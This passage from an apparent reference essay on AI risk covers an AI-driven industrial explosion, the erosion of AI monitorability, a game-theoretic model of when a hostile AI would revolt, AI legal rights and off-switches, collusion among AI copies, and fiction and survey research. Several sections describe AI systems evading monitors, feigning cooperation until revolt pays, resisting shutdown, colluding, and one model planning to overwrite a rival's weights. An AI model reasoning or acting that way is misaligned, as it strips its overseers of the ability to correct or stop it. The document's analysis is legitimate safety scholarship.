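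Most of the growth comes at the end. After doubling every year for 13 years, the factories would weigh about 820,000 tonnes, less than a thousandth of the final total. People who judged the danger by the factories' size alone might think it minor for more than half the period. If the factories doubled every month instead, people would have ten months from when the factories reached 820,000 tonnes until they reached the final total.

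### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI could set off this kind of growth on Earth. It would start later than an intelligence explosion and move more slowly, because building robots takes longer than copying software. In the first of their three stages, AI would direct human workers, perhaps raising physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots, and eventually very small machines would do the building.

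In the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to take about a year to double at first. One of their estimates is based on American factories, which add about $2.6 trillion in value each year using buildings and equipment worth about $5.4 trillion. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years, and they think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

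They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. They estimate that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, the first three doublings in the number of robots would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. All 23 doublings would take about six years.

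Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doublings might eventually take days or weeks. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. When they extend their cost curves as far as the Earth's energy supply allows, their middle estimate is a few hours and their most aggressive is less than a second. The last figure is so implausible that the curves shouldn't be extended that far. The biological comparison is better, but it leaves out the work of building chip factories, which the machines would need and fruit flies don't. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its methods.

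Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate of the starting speed in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). The article uses official tables showing what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. If an industry needs steel, the steelmakers need ore and electricity, and the power companies need steel. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind the article, adds how much equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. Binder uses these figures to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Von Neumann devised this method as well.

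*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy in which AI and robots did all the work could double about once a year with no new technology. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have nobody to work in them. Even if half its output went to consumption, the automated economy would double every 20 months. A later part of the paper allows for better production methods and puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

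These figures show how fast such an economy could grow once robots do all the physical work, but not when robots will be able to do it. At present, industry stops without people. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder similarly criticized the analysis for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but giving very little indication of how likely it is.

### Mining, energy and construction

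Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow growth. But that 1% reflects the ores people mine today. In a comment on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, which presents the same calculation, a reader estimated that getting the present supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Manufacturers would use less of these metals as prices rose, but electronics depends on gold. The lunar study supports both sides, because rare elements became extremely expensive, but a design with fewer elements avoided most of the cost. Davidson and Hadshar note that shortages have never capped economic growth. But past economies took decades to double, so engineers had much more time to find substitutes than they would if the economy doubled every year.

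The need for energy would slow growth in the early years. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations need so much equipment. He expects the whole economy to take closer to two years than one to double if it doesn't use fossil fuels. Later, factories would meet the same heat limit as grey goo. Davidson and Hadshar warn that producing much more energy than the Earth receives from the sun would make the planet uninhabitable. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far, if each used as much power as a human body.

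Construction time is a stronger objection to doublings every few weeks. A new factory currently takes one to two years to build, and it makes nothing until it is ready. If each unit of equipment produces p units of new equipment a year, and each new unit takes L years to start working, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = p × e^(−gL)

The exponential appears because the factories opening today were started L years ago, when industry was smaller. The doubling time is 0.69/g.

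| Output of new equipment | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value each year | About 8 months | About 15 months |
| Ten times its own value each year | About 4 weeks | About 5 months |

Machines that work ten times as fast make growth ten times as fast if there is no construction delay, but only about three times as fast if construction takes a year. Binder also finds that these delays matter more at higher growth rates, though the basic estimate stays well under two years when he includes them. An economy that doubled every month would have to build its factories in weeks, which would probably require new kinds of factory.

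Chips combine several of these problems. Binder notes that the chips and robots needed for automation are a small share of output, and that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely change the result. But a factory that needs a chip can't use steel of equal value instead, and only a few firms know how to make the best chips. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck, but doubted that it would prevent fairly rapid growth. Together, these objections make a doubling every year or two, after a slower start, much easier to defend than a doubling every month.

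### Intelligence or replication

Once it existed, grey goo could do harm without intelligence or any dislike of people, simply by eating and multiplying as bacteria do. Designing it would take intelligence, because nobody knows how to do it. A very capable AI might work it out, or help a person do so. The replicators could change their behaviour only by evolving, so a defence that worked against one would probably work against most of the others.

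Factories that build factories would constantly need intelligence to find ore, repair machines and deal with shortages, so designers could keep control by supplying it from outside. Freitas favours a "broadcast architecture", in which replicators stop working without external instructions. In the NASA team's terms, the designers deliberately leave out information closure. This protects well against runaway machines, but not against an adversarial AI that sends the instructions.

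Governments and companies have their own reasons to build this industry, so an AI would not need to build it in secret from a 100-tonne seed. Binder points out that if industry doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times the output of its rivals and can make weapons without many workers or soldiers. If people handed such an economy to AI systems to run, the systems would no longer depend on human labour. That dependence is the main reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone today and keep running. The speed of replication would then determine how soon people lost that protection. Whether people came to harm would depend on the AI systems' goals and on who could still stop the machines.

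## What could hold back an AI that had turned against people

People could stop a hostile AI by noticing what it was doing and switching it off. If they failed, it might still hold back because it expected to gain more from working with people than from fighting them, or other AI systems might block it. Unlike a ban on development, these limits would matter only once a dangerous system existed.

### Detection and shutdown

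Oversight is the last of the four routes to survival that Cappelen and colleagues describe, and researchers are working on several tools for it. A lie detector for AI would compare a model's statements with what it internally represents as true. A company can also require human approval for dangerous actions or build in a shutdown switch. But the person who gives approval can miss a warning, a programmer can make a mistake in the monitoring software, and a switch can fail. Cappelen and colleagues call these weak points bottlenecks. They doubt that oversight could protect humanity for thousands of years, because even small risks add up.

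If each year brings a 0.1% chance of a failure from which humanity never recovers, the chance of getting through n years is 0.999^n. That is about 90% for a century but only 37% for a thousand years.

| Chance of a fatal failure each year | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |

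The table assumes the risk never changes. If it started at 0.1% and shrank by a hundredth of its value every year, the chance of never having a fatal failure would be about 90%. So oversight doesn't have to be nearly perfect at the start, as long as it keeps improving. Optimists hope AI will help improve it, since a more capable AI could also be a better safety researcher.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that progress in safety will probably be uneven. From time to time AI will gain a new ability that existing safety tools can't handle, and people will be in danger until the tools catch up. A 5% chance of disaster in one year out of every fifty, with no danger in the other years, would leave humanity a 36% chance of surviving a thousand years. Developers will also go on building stronger systems while the existing ones seem safe, and may be tempted to give up a little control for a large gain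 in power.

The figure of 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much lower than the rate at which monitors fail. A failure is fatal only if the AI is able and willing to exploit it and people cannot stop the AI afterwards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, got past OpenAI's controls, but people recovered.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc doubts that AI systems would be willing to destroy humanity. Svarc argues that a conflict of goals need not end in destruction, and that anyone who predicts destruction should explain how the conflict would lead to it. Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks an AI's other goals, such as avoiding violence or deferring to people, could outweigh its interest in power. Svarc was writing about AI systems' goals, not monitoring, but if this view is right, many lapses in oversight would do little harm.

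Svarc compares AI systems to countries, which often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that countries hold back partly because they fear retaliation, and that this deterrent works only between opponents of roughly similar strength. People might have no way to threaten a superintelligence. The three also argue that over thousands of years even countries pose a serious risk of extinction.

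Another critic, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, suggests the job is harder than it looks because risk can build up slowly across many connected systems, as it does before a financial crisis. Banks that run short of cash can normally borrow from each other, so nobody is alarmed as they all gradually reduce their reserves. Then a shock arrives that the whole system is too weak to absorb. Similarly, people could check every AI system separately and miss a weakness in how companies, armies and governments depend on them all. Vredenburgh proposes testing the resilience of the whole, as central banks do with stress tests, but says researchers still have to work out how.

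Monitoring seems to be getting harder. Developers typically use one leading AI model to watch another, as the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both, and tries to block harmful actions before they happen. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. In May 2026 the institute warned, in a report drawing on 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless somebody intervened. It then tracked the properties that make models monitorable as it tested new models before their release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

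This counts against the hopeful calculation above, in which the risk falls every year, though it doesn't mean that models are already evading their monitors in everyday use. A monitor that relies on written reasoning gets less evidence if a model can plan without writing the plan down, and a more capable model may do more damage before anyone notices. Developers could find other ways to monitor models or give agents less access, but they would have to do so as fast as the old methods weakened.

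### When revolt would pay

An AI that had slipped past its monitors would still have to decide whether an attack was worth the risk. Let victory be worth 1 to the AI, defeat 0, and continued cooperation c. If a revolt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Revolt is therefore worthwhile for the AI only if p is greater than c. If c is 0.6, the AI needs a better than 60% chance of winning. If c is 0.1, an 11% chance is enough, even though the revolt would fail almost nine times in ten. An AI that expects its owner to delete it next week has a c close to 0, so almost any chance of winning would make revolt worthwhile.

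People can make revolt less attractive by improving their defences, which lowers p, or by giving the AI more to lose, which raises c. How much they would have to give it depends on what it wants. Suppose victory would bring control of all the world's resources. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible might value resources in proportion to their amount, so people would have to give it 60% of them to bring c to 0.6. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of its share, 36% would be enough, and 1% would bring c to 0.1. An AI that cared only about an obscure branch of mathematics might be almost completely satisfied with one data centre.

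The rule assumes that the AI estimates its chances correctly. If thousands of systems made the estimate separately, some would probably be overconfident and revolt when cooperating would serve them better. The AI can also wait. With c = 0.6 and p = 0.3, it does better to cooperate today, but if it expects p to reach 0.9 in five years, it may do better still to cooperate until then and revolt. People would see five years of good behaviour and might trust it with more, which would raise p. So a long peace is weak evidence that the terms are good enough to last.

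### Giving AI systems something to lose

Some lawyers and philosophers think that legal rights could raise c. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin by describing how the present law encourages conflict. An AI system is the property of the company that made it. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. An AI that understands this has a reason to strike first, and people who understand that have a reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs as an example:

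| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

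The obvious ways to restrain a hostile AI don't work well. Threatening to punish it adds little if it already expects its owner to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off would benefit the AI only by making people worse off, and they might break the promise as the AI became more capable. No court would be left to enforce a peace treaty if either side broke it by wiping out the other.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Each deal would benefit both sides and be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. If these deals added 500 a year to each side's payoff from peace, that payoff would total 5,500 after five years, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. Once an AI owned property,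 courts could also deter fraud or violence by threatening to take some of it away.

Salib and Goldstein point out that countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war. This gives the proposal some support, though Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before 1914. A more specific worry is that wealth would raise p as well as c. Suppose an AI grew rich enough to buy data centres and hire people, raising c from 0.1 to 0.6 and p, its chance of winning, from 5% to 70%. It would have had no reason to revolt while it was poor but would have one once it was rich. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI systems might use their rights to gain power. They think this is less likely to lead to harm than it seems, because the same rights make peace more valuable.

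The proposal is weakest against an AI much stronger than people. Salib and Goldstein designed it for systems of very roughly human ability, for which war would be a gamble. They concede that an overwhelmingly powerful AI might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Its chance of winning, p, would be close to 1, so it would hold back only if cooperation were worth almost as much to it as victory. The example of 500 a year also assumes that growth stops once one side has destroyed the other. An AI that could run the economy by itself would keep growing after it won, and would lose only what people had been contributing.

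Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful for longer than many expect, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce $1,000 of research or $50 of bookkeeping in an hour, while a person can produce $20 of bookkeeping. The AI is better at both, but it would still gain by paying somebody $75 for two and a half hours of bookkeeping, because this would free an hour of its time for research.

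Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people only while its own time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for $1 an hour, it would give a task such as bookkeeping to the copy. Comparative advantage also shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than robbing them. If a person's work is worth $60 a day to the AI, but the land and electricity that person uses could earn it $200 a day, it would gain more by taking them. The argument for trade is therefore fairly good while AI systems need human workers to run power stations and chip factories, and much weaker once they don't.

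### Rights and the off-switch

Giving AI systems rights might make them harder to switch off. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have raised this worry. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that governments can already quarantine people, detain them before trial or commit them to hospital against their will, even though those people have rights. They argue that under American law a government could similarly require an off-switch that suspends an AI and saves its weights and current state, though permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

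The problem arises only if the law treats an AI as a natural person, the way it treats a human being. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the kind of rights that companies have, and a government can dissolve a company. Alexander and Simon don't think today's models qualify as natural persons, and they don't recommend building any that would. They call their proposal a plan B in case a ban on such systems fails.

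Their practical argument is that filling in the legal paperwork and switching off a cooperative AI is easier than fighting one that resists. An AI that expects to run again after a safety review loses less by obeying, so suspension can raise c. But it could also make defeat less bad. If a defeated rebel could expect to run again, defeat might be worth 0.2 instead of 0. With c = 0.6, revolt would then be worthwhile at any chance of success above 50%, rather than above 60%. Governments would have to treat obedient systems clearly better than rebels, and the systems would have to believe that they would.

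A legal right to switch off an AI achieves little if the AI has already copied itself to computers around the world. Salib and Goldstein cite work by Michael Vermeer of RAND suggesting that people might then have to shut down the entire internet. That would disrupt banks, hospitals and the authorities' own communications, so governments would probably hesitate, and the AI could use the delay.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights. An AI would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and nobody could take them away, much as nobody may take away a person's right to bodily integrity. One objection is that a superintelligence might accept this contract while it was the safest choice and break it later. The paper replies that AI systems would also need the contract to protect them from one another. If so, peace would depend partly on the systems remaining a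 danger to each other.

### When AI systems would check one another

In a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that if there were many superhuman AI systems, those that shared human goals might restrain those that did not. People could then survive even if they could not detect or disable the dangerous systems themselves. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible addition to their original four routes to survival. They connect it with "scalable oversight", a field of research in which weaker AI systems help people control stronger ones, and each trustworthy system would help test the next.

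In one simple model, having many AI systems is safer than having one. Any superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. If there are many, about half of them are aligned. As long as they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones end up with about half of the world's resources, and humanity survives. Most people would prefer a guaranteed half of the resources to a 50% chance of getting all of them.

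However, the model assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If ten systems each had an independent 50% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten were misaligned would be about one in a thousand. But companies train their systems in similar ways, and may use one system to help train the next. If a single flaw in the training method determined the outcome for all ten, that chance would be one in two.

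Cappelen and colleagues add several doubts. The AI systems might fight instead of bargaining. A misaligned system might be able to destroy humanity even if aligned ones tried to stop it, since releasing a virus could be easier than protecting everybody from it. Aligned systems might also be weaker, because their makers had traded some capability for safety, and would then get less from any bargain. Cappelen and colleagues don't say whether one superintelligence or many would be safer.

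Even AI systems that did not care about people might stop one another from taking over. If their goals conflicted, each would have a reason to watch for takeover attempts by the others and to expose or block them, and people might survive as a result. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a special case of oversight and think it has the same weakness, because the balance would have to last for thousands of years while the systems kept changing. If industry run by AI could double every year, even a short lead might upset the balance.

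### Collusion

AI systems might also join forces against people, and the revolt calculation suggests this would be easiest for copies that share a final goal. Suppose ten systems would have an 80% chance of winning together. If they want different things, value resources in proportion to their amount and would share the winnings equally, victory is worth 0.1 to each and the revolt is worth 0.08, slightly less than cooperating with people at c = 0.1. But if they are copies with the same final goal, that goal benefits whichever copy controls the resources, so the revolt is worth 0.8 to each.

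Salib and Goldstein argue in a footnote that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best seen as a single decision-maker, even if there are millions of them. They also think the first AI of human-level ability might draw investment away from competitors. A world with a billion AI systems could therefore contain only a few real rivals, or none.

Developers use AI models to monitor other AI models. A monitor that is a copy of the agent it watches may share the agent's goals, and even if it doesn't, it would probably share the agent's blind spots. A model from another company would be a more independent check, but it would have to be capable enough to follow what the agent was doing.

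The AI agents in the recent Hugging Face incident worked together even though they were copies of two different models, but in the test described by ThaiCERT, agents with conflicting tasks attacked one another. In both cases, whether the agents' immediate tasks were compatible seems to have mattered a good deal.

An AI that competes with another AI doesn't necessarily side with people. Cappelen and colleagues mention an experiment by Meinke and colleagues in which a model planned to replace a competing model's weights with its own. Doing so would also have overridden people's choice of which model to run. None of these cases tested whether an AI would protect people from another AI when that meant giving up something it wanted.

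If powerful AI systems did fight, they could harm people without meaning to. Two systems fighting over computing power might try to cut off each other's electricity, and hospitals and water pumps use the same grid. As long as the systems relied on human workers, each would have a reason to protect its own workers and attack its rival's, as countries at war have bombed each other's factories. An agreement between the systems could end the fighting, but they would have no reason to include people in it unless some of the systems cared about people or still needed them.

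## Stories of rebellious creations and what people expect of AI

People's expectations of AI partly determine whether they use safeguards against it in time, and most people met hostile machines in fiction long before they used a capable one. The basic plot, in which a servant turns on the person who made it, is old. The servant's reasons vary widely between stories, and only some resemble those AI researchers propose.

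### Why the creations rebel

In Jewish folklore, a golem is a figure of clay or mud that a learned man brings to life with holy words. The Christian writer Christoph Arnold recorded a Polish version in a letter of 1674. In it, Rabbi Eliyahu of Chełm made a golem to do his housework and wrote the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. Erasing one letter would leave the word for "dead" and stop the golem. But it kept growing, and when the rabbi wanted to stop it, he could no longer reach its forehead. He told it to take off its boots and rubbed out the letter when it bent down. The golem turned back into clay, which fell on him and killed him.

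This golem never disobeys, but it grows too powerful for its off-switch, and its owner waits too long to use it. Researchers fear something similar if AI improves faster than the methods for controlling it. The better-known golem of Prague, which German-language writers made popular in the 1830s and 1840s, does run wild. In some versions this happens because the rabbi forgot to deactivate it before the Sabbath, and in others because someone rejected its love. The scholar Gershom Scholem compared the golem to a computer as early as 1965, when he spoke at the dedication of a new computer and called it "The Golem of Rehovoth", according to the National Library of Israel.

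In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818, original text on Project Gutenberg), the creature revolts because he is mistreated. He describes how villagers drove him away with stones when he came looking for food. He hid beside a cottage and stole from the family who lived there, but stopped when he saw that they were hungry and secretly gathered firewood for them instead. He becomes a murderer only after both his maker and this family have rejected him. The research argument does not depend on mistreatment, since an AI that its makers had treated well could still have the wrong goal. The novel comes closer to modern worries when Victor Frankenstein destroys the female companion he has been making because he fears that the pair would have children and overrun the Earth.

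The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play about artificial workers made of living tissue. The manager of the factory that produces them compares making robots to making "gasoline motors" and insists that a working machine must not feel happy or play the piano. One of the factory's scientists later makes some robots more like people, and those robots come to hate their masters and want to rule. By then robots do most of the world's work and fight its wars. The robots kill everyone except one builder, then find that nobody left alive knows how to make more of them.

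Human feelings cause this revolt, which is consistent with Pinker and LeCun's objection that engineers could leave out the wish to dominate. The rest of the plot fits the research better, because people hand over work and weapons for ordinary commercial reasons. The victorious rebels then discover too late that they still depended on human skill.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), by Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke, the computer HAL runs a spaceship and kills most of its crew after learning that they may disconnect it. The film never fully explains HAL's first mistakes. In Clarke's novel, HAL is ordered to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts, which conflicts with its basic commitment to accurate information. HAL receives conflicting instructions and then resists shutdown for the sake of its mission, which is close to what Omohundro later described. I. J. Good, who had proposed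 the idea of an intelligence explosion, advised Kubrick on the film.

Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator* (1984), decides that all people are a threat. In the 1991 sequel, we learn that its operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to switch it off, and that it started a nuclear war to stop them. This motive also fits the research argument that an AI might strike first because it expects people to shut it down. Skynet's method fits that argument badly, because a nuclear war would wreck the factories and power stations it needed. RAND's researchers also found that such a war would probably leave survivors, whom the film needs to fight the robots.

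### Fears that come with hopes

Isaac Asimov called the fear that a creation will destroy its maker the "Frankenstein complex". He thought it a poor guide to engineering. People put handles on knives and insulation on electric wires, and he expected them to build safeguards into robots too. The robots in his stories follow Three Laws, which forbid them to harm people, require them to obey, and allow them to protect themselves only when this conflicts with neither of the other two.

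Asimov's plots are less reassuring than his essays, because many of them show the laws going wrong. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy quietly ruin the careers of people who oppose them, because they have concluded that humanity is safer under their guidance. Nobody dies, and the machines still believe they are obeying the laws, but the outcome is disempowerment by the definition this reference uses.

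Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal examined 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and sorted their themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for longer lives but fear becoming less human. They hope to be free of work but fear that nobody will need them. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will lose interest in one another, and they hope for power over enemies but fear that the machines will turn on them. In each pair, the difference between the hope and the fear is whether humans are in control. Dihal argues in a lecture that the hopes are hard to separate from the fears, because a machine needs humanlike qualities to fulfil these hopes, and the same qualities would let it choose not to.

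*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people in Britain on all eight ideas. The table gives the main results, with the hope listed before the fear in each cell.

| Hope / fear | Had heard of it | Felt concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality / inhumanity | 19% / 13% | 21% / 38% | 19% / 12% |
| Ease / obsolescence | 53% / 55% | 13% / 51% | 48% / 35% |
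| Gratification / alienation | 16% / 20% | 30% / 51% | 18% / 18% |
| Dominance / uprising | 30% / 44% | 34% / 45% | 42% / 30% |

The idea of an AI uprising was well known, but more people worried about obsolescence and alienation. The survey also described an uprising very mildly, as AI that "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", so somebody could agree without expecting a revolt. When 622 of the participants explained in their own words what AI is, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Cave and colleagues rightly draw no conclusion from so few. People can also take an idea from a film without remembering where they got it.

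### Japanese and Western stories

According to a popular theory, Japanese people are relaxed about robots because they grew up with Astro Boy, a kind robot who first appeared in a 1952 comic by Osamu Tezuka, while Westerners grew up with the Terminator. In some versions, another reason is the belief in Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, that objects can have spirits.

Some evidence suggests that Japanese and American attitudes differ. In a 2023 Ipsos survey of 31 countries, about a quarter of Japanese participants said that products using AI made them nervous, compared with more than six in ten Americans. Studies of attitudes to robots have found less of a gap. Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots to 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. MacDorman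 and colleagues (2009) compared staff at a Japanese and an American university, partly with timed tests that reveal associations people may not admit to. Both groups associated weapons more readily with robots than with humans.

These samples do not represent whole countries. About half of Bartneck's participants, for instance, came from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. But the results do not support the idea that the Terminator made Americans unusually hostile to robots.

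The stories also differ less than the theory requires. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, and Tezuka's own *Metropolis* (1949) includes a robot revolt. Western audiences have long had friendly robots such as R2-D2 and Commander Data. Even if attitudes and stories both differed sharply, that wouldn't show that one caused the other. Japan also has an ageing workforce, a large robot industry and a government that promotes it, any of which could make machines more welcome.

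### How fiction can mislead in both directions

People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it. In an experiment published by the psychologist John Carroll in 1978, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election thought he was more likely to win, and those who had imagined Gerald Ford winning thought the same of Ford. A film shows viewers an event with actors and music, so they don't have to imagine it themselves.

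Detail makes a story more convincing, although every added detail makes it less probable. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, which can't be right, because relations end in every case where both events happen.

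Yudkowsky applied this kind of research to AI in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He objected to discussions of AI that begin with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, because screenwriters invent events to please an audience. He thought films did harm even though hardly anybody treats them as documentaries. Someone who has just heard about the Terminator starts from that picture and adjusts it, perhaps by deciding that the robots would be less violent, and never considers the many possible AIs that are nothing like it.

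Bostrom described a related "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). If novels and films shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make a good plot. He observed that films rarely show humanity going extinct suddenly, without warning or a successor. Such an extinction would be dull to watch, but it might be more probable than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots.

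A good plot usually needs a villain that somebody can beat. In the Terminator films, Skynet can build a time machine but repeatedly loses to a few people. In 2001: A Space Odyssey, one astronaut disconnects HAL with a simple tool. Such stories may lead viewers to expect malice and robot soldiers, and so to fear AI too much, while also overestimating their chances against it. Viewers may also look for the wrong warning signs. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe involves no villain or battle, so these films would not help anyone recognise it.

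An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories in Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books make the dangers of superintelligence easy to discuss, but that these dangers aren't necessarily the greatest risk. That warning applies to researchers too. The middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and destroys humanity. They present it as an illustration, but readers may find it more persuasive than the argument it illustrates, for the reasons Yudkowsky gave in 2007.

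Resemblance to a film can also make people dismiss a danger without examining it. When the political scientist Emma Hoes announced a study of public concern about AI, she called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, calls the phrase inappropriate. The phrase is not an argument against the scenario, because an event's appearance in films makes it neither more nor less likely to happen.

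### What experiments have measured

Most research on public attitudes to AI cannot show what causes them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, while only about 12% used survey experiments, in which researchers show different people different material and compare their answers.

Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) asked 379 older adults, with an average age of 66, which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who remembered more robots were less anxious about them, contrary to the theory that films like The Terminator make people fear robots. Perhaps familiar characters are reassuring, but people who already like robots may also watch more films about them. Mara and Appel (2015) avoided this problem with a small experiment, in which some of the 75 participants read a science-fiction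 story before meeting a humanlike robot. Those participants found the robot less eerie than the others did, so the effect of fiction apparently depends on the story.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as if it were a person affects how the public sees it. They analysed answers from 815 people in the United States, collected between January and May 2026. Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, either about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these packets described the AI as something that "thinks" and "decides", and the rest described it as something that people use or that produces an output. A smaller group read a "Doomsday" packet on the dangers of AI. It contained only nonfiction: extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper, a newspaper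 article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on AI models that turn against their employers.

The table shows the average change in each group after reading, on five-point scales.

| Packet | People | View of AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing | Agreement that people may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
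| Language models, plain wording | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Humanlike wording made little or no difference. The Doomsday packet made people view AI's effect on society less favourably, by a tenth of the scale's range. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change and no change. The data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change for views of AI's effect on society, and about 37 times better for confidence in safety testing. A large Bayes factor means that the change is almost certainly real, but does not measure its size.

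The result on losing control was inconclusive, partly because the questions changed. Before reading, participants judged mild statements, such as that people may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, including that people may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, as expected with stronger statements, but it fell least among those who had read the Doomsday packet. The packet may have raised this fear too, although Hou and colleagues did not test the difference between the groups. They also measured opinions straight after the reading, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. A lifetime of films might affect opinions more than one packet does, or the effects of both might fade.

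Some critics worry that extinction stories make people care less about harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

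The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distract from present harms comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and in the larger third experiment the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance. Whatever they had read, people considered present harms more likely than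 extinction.

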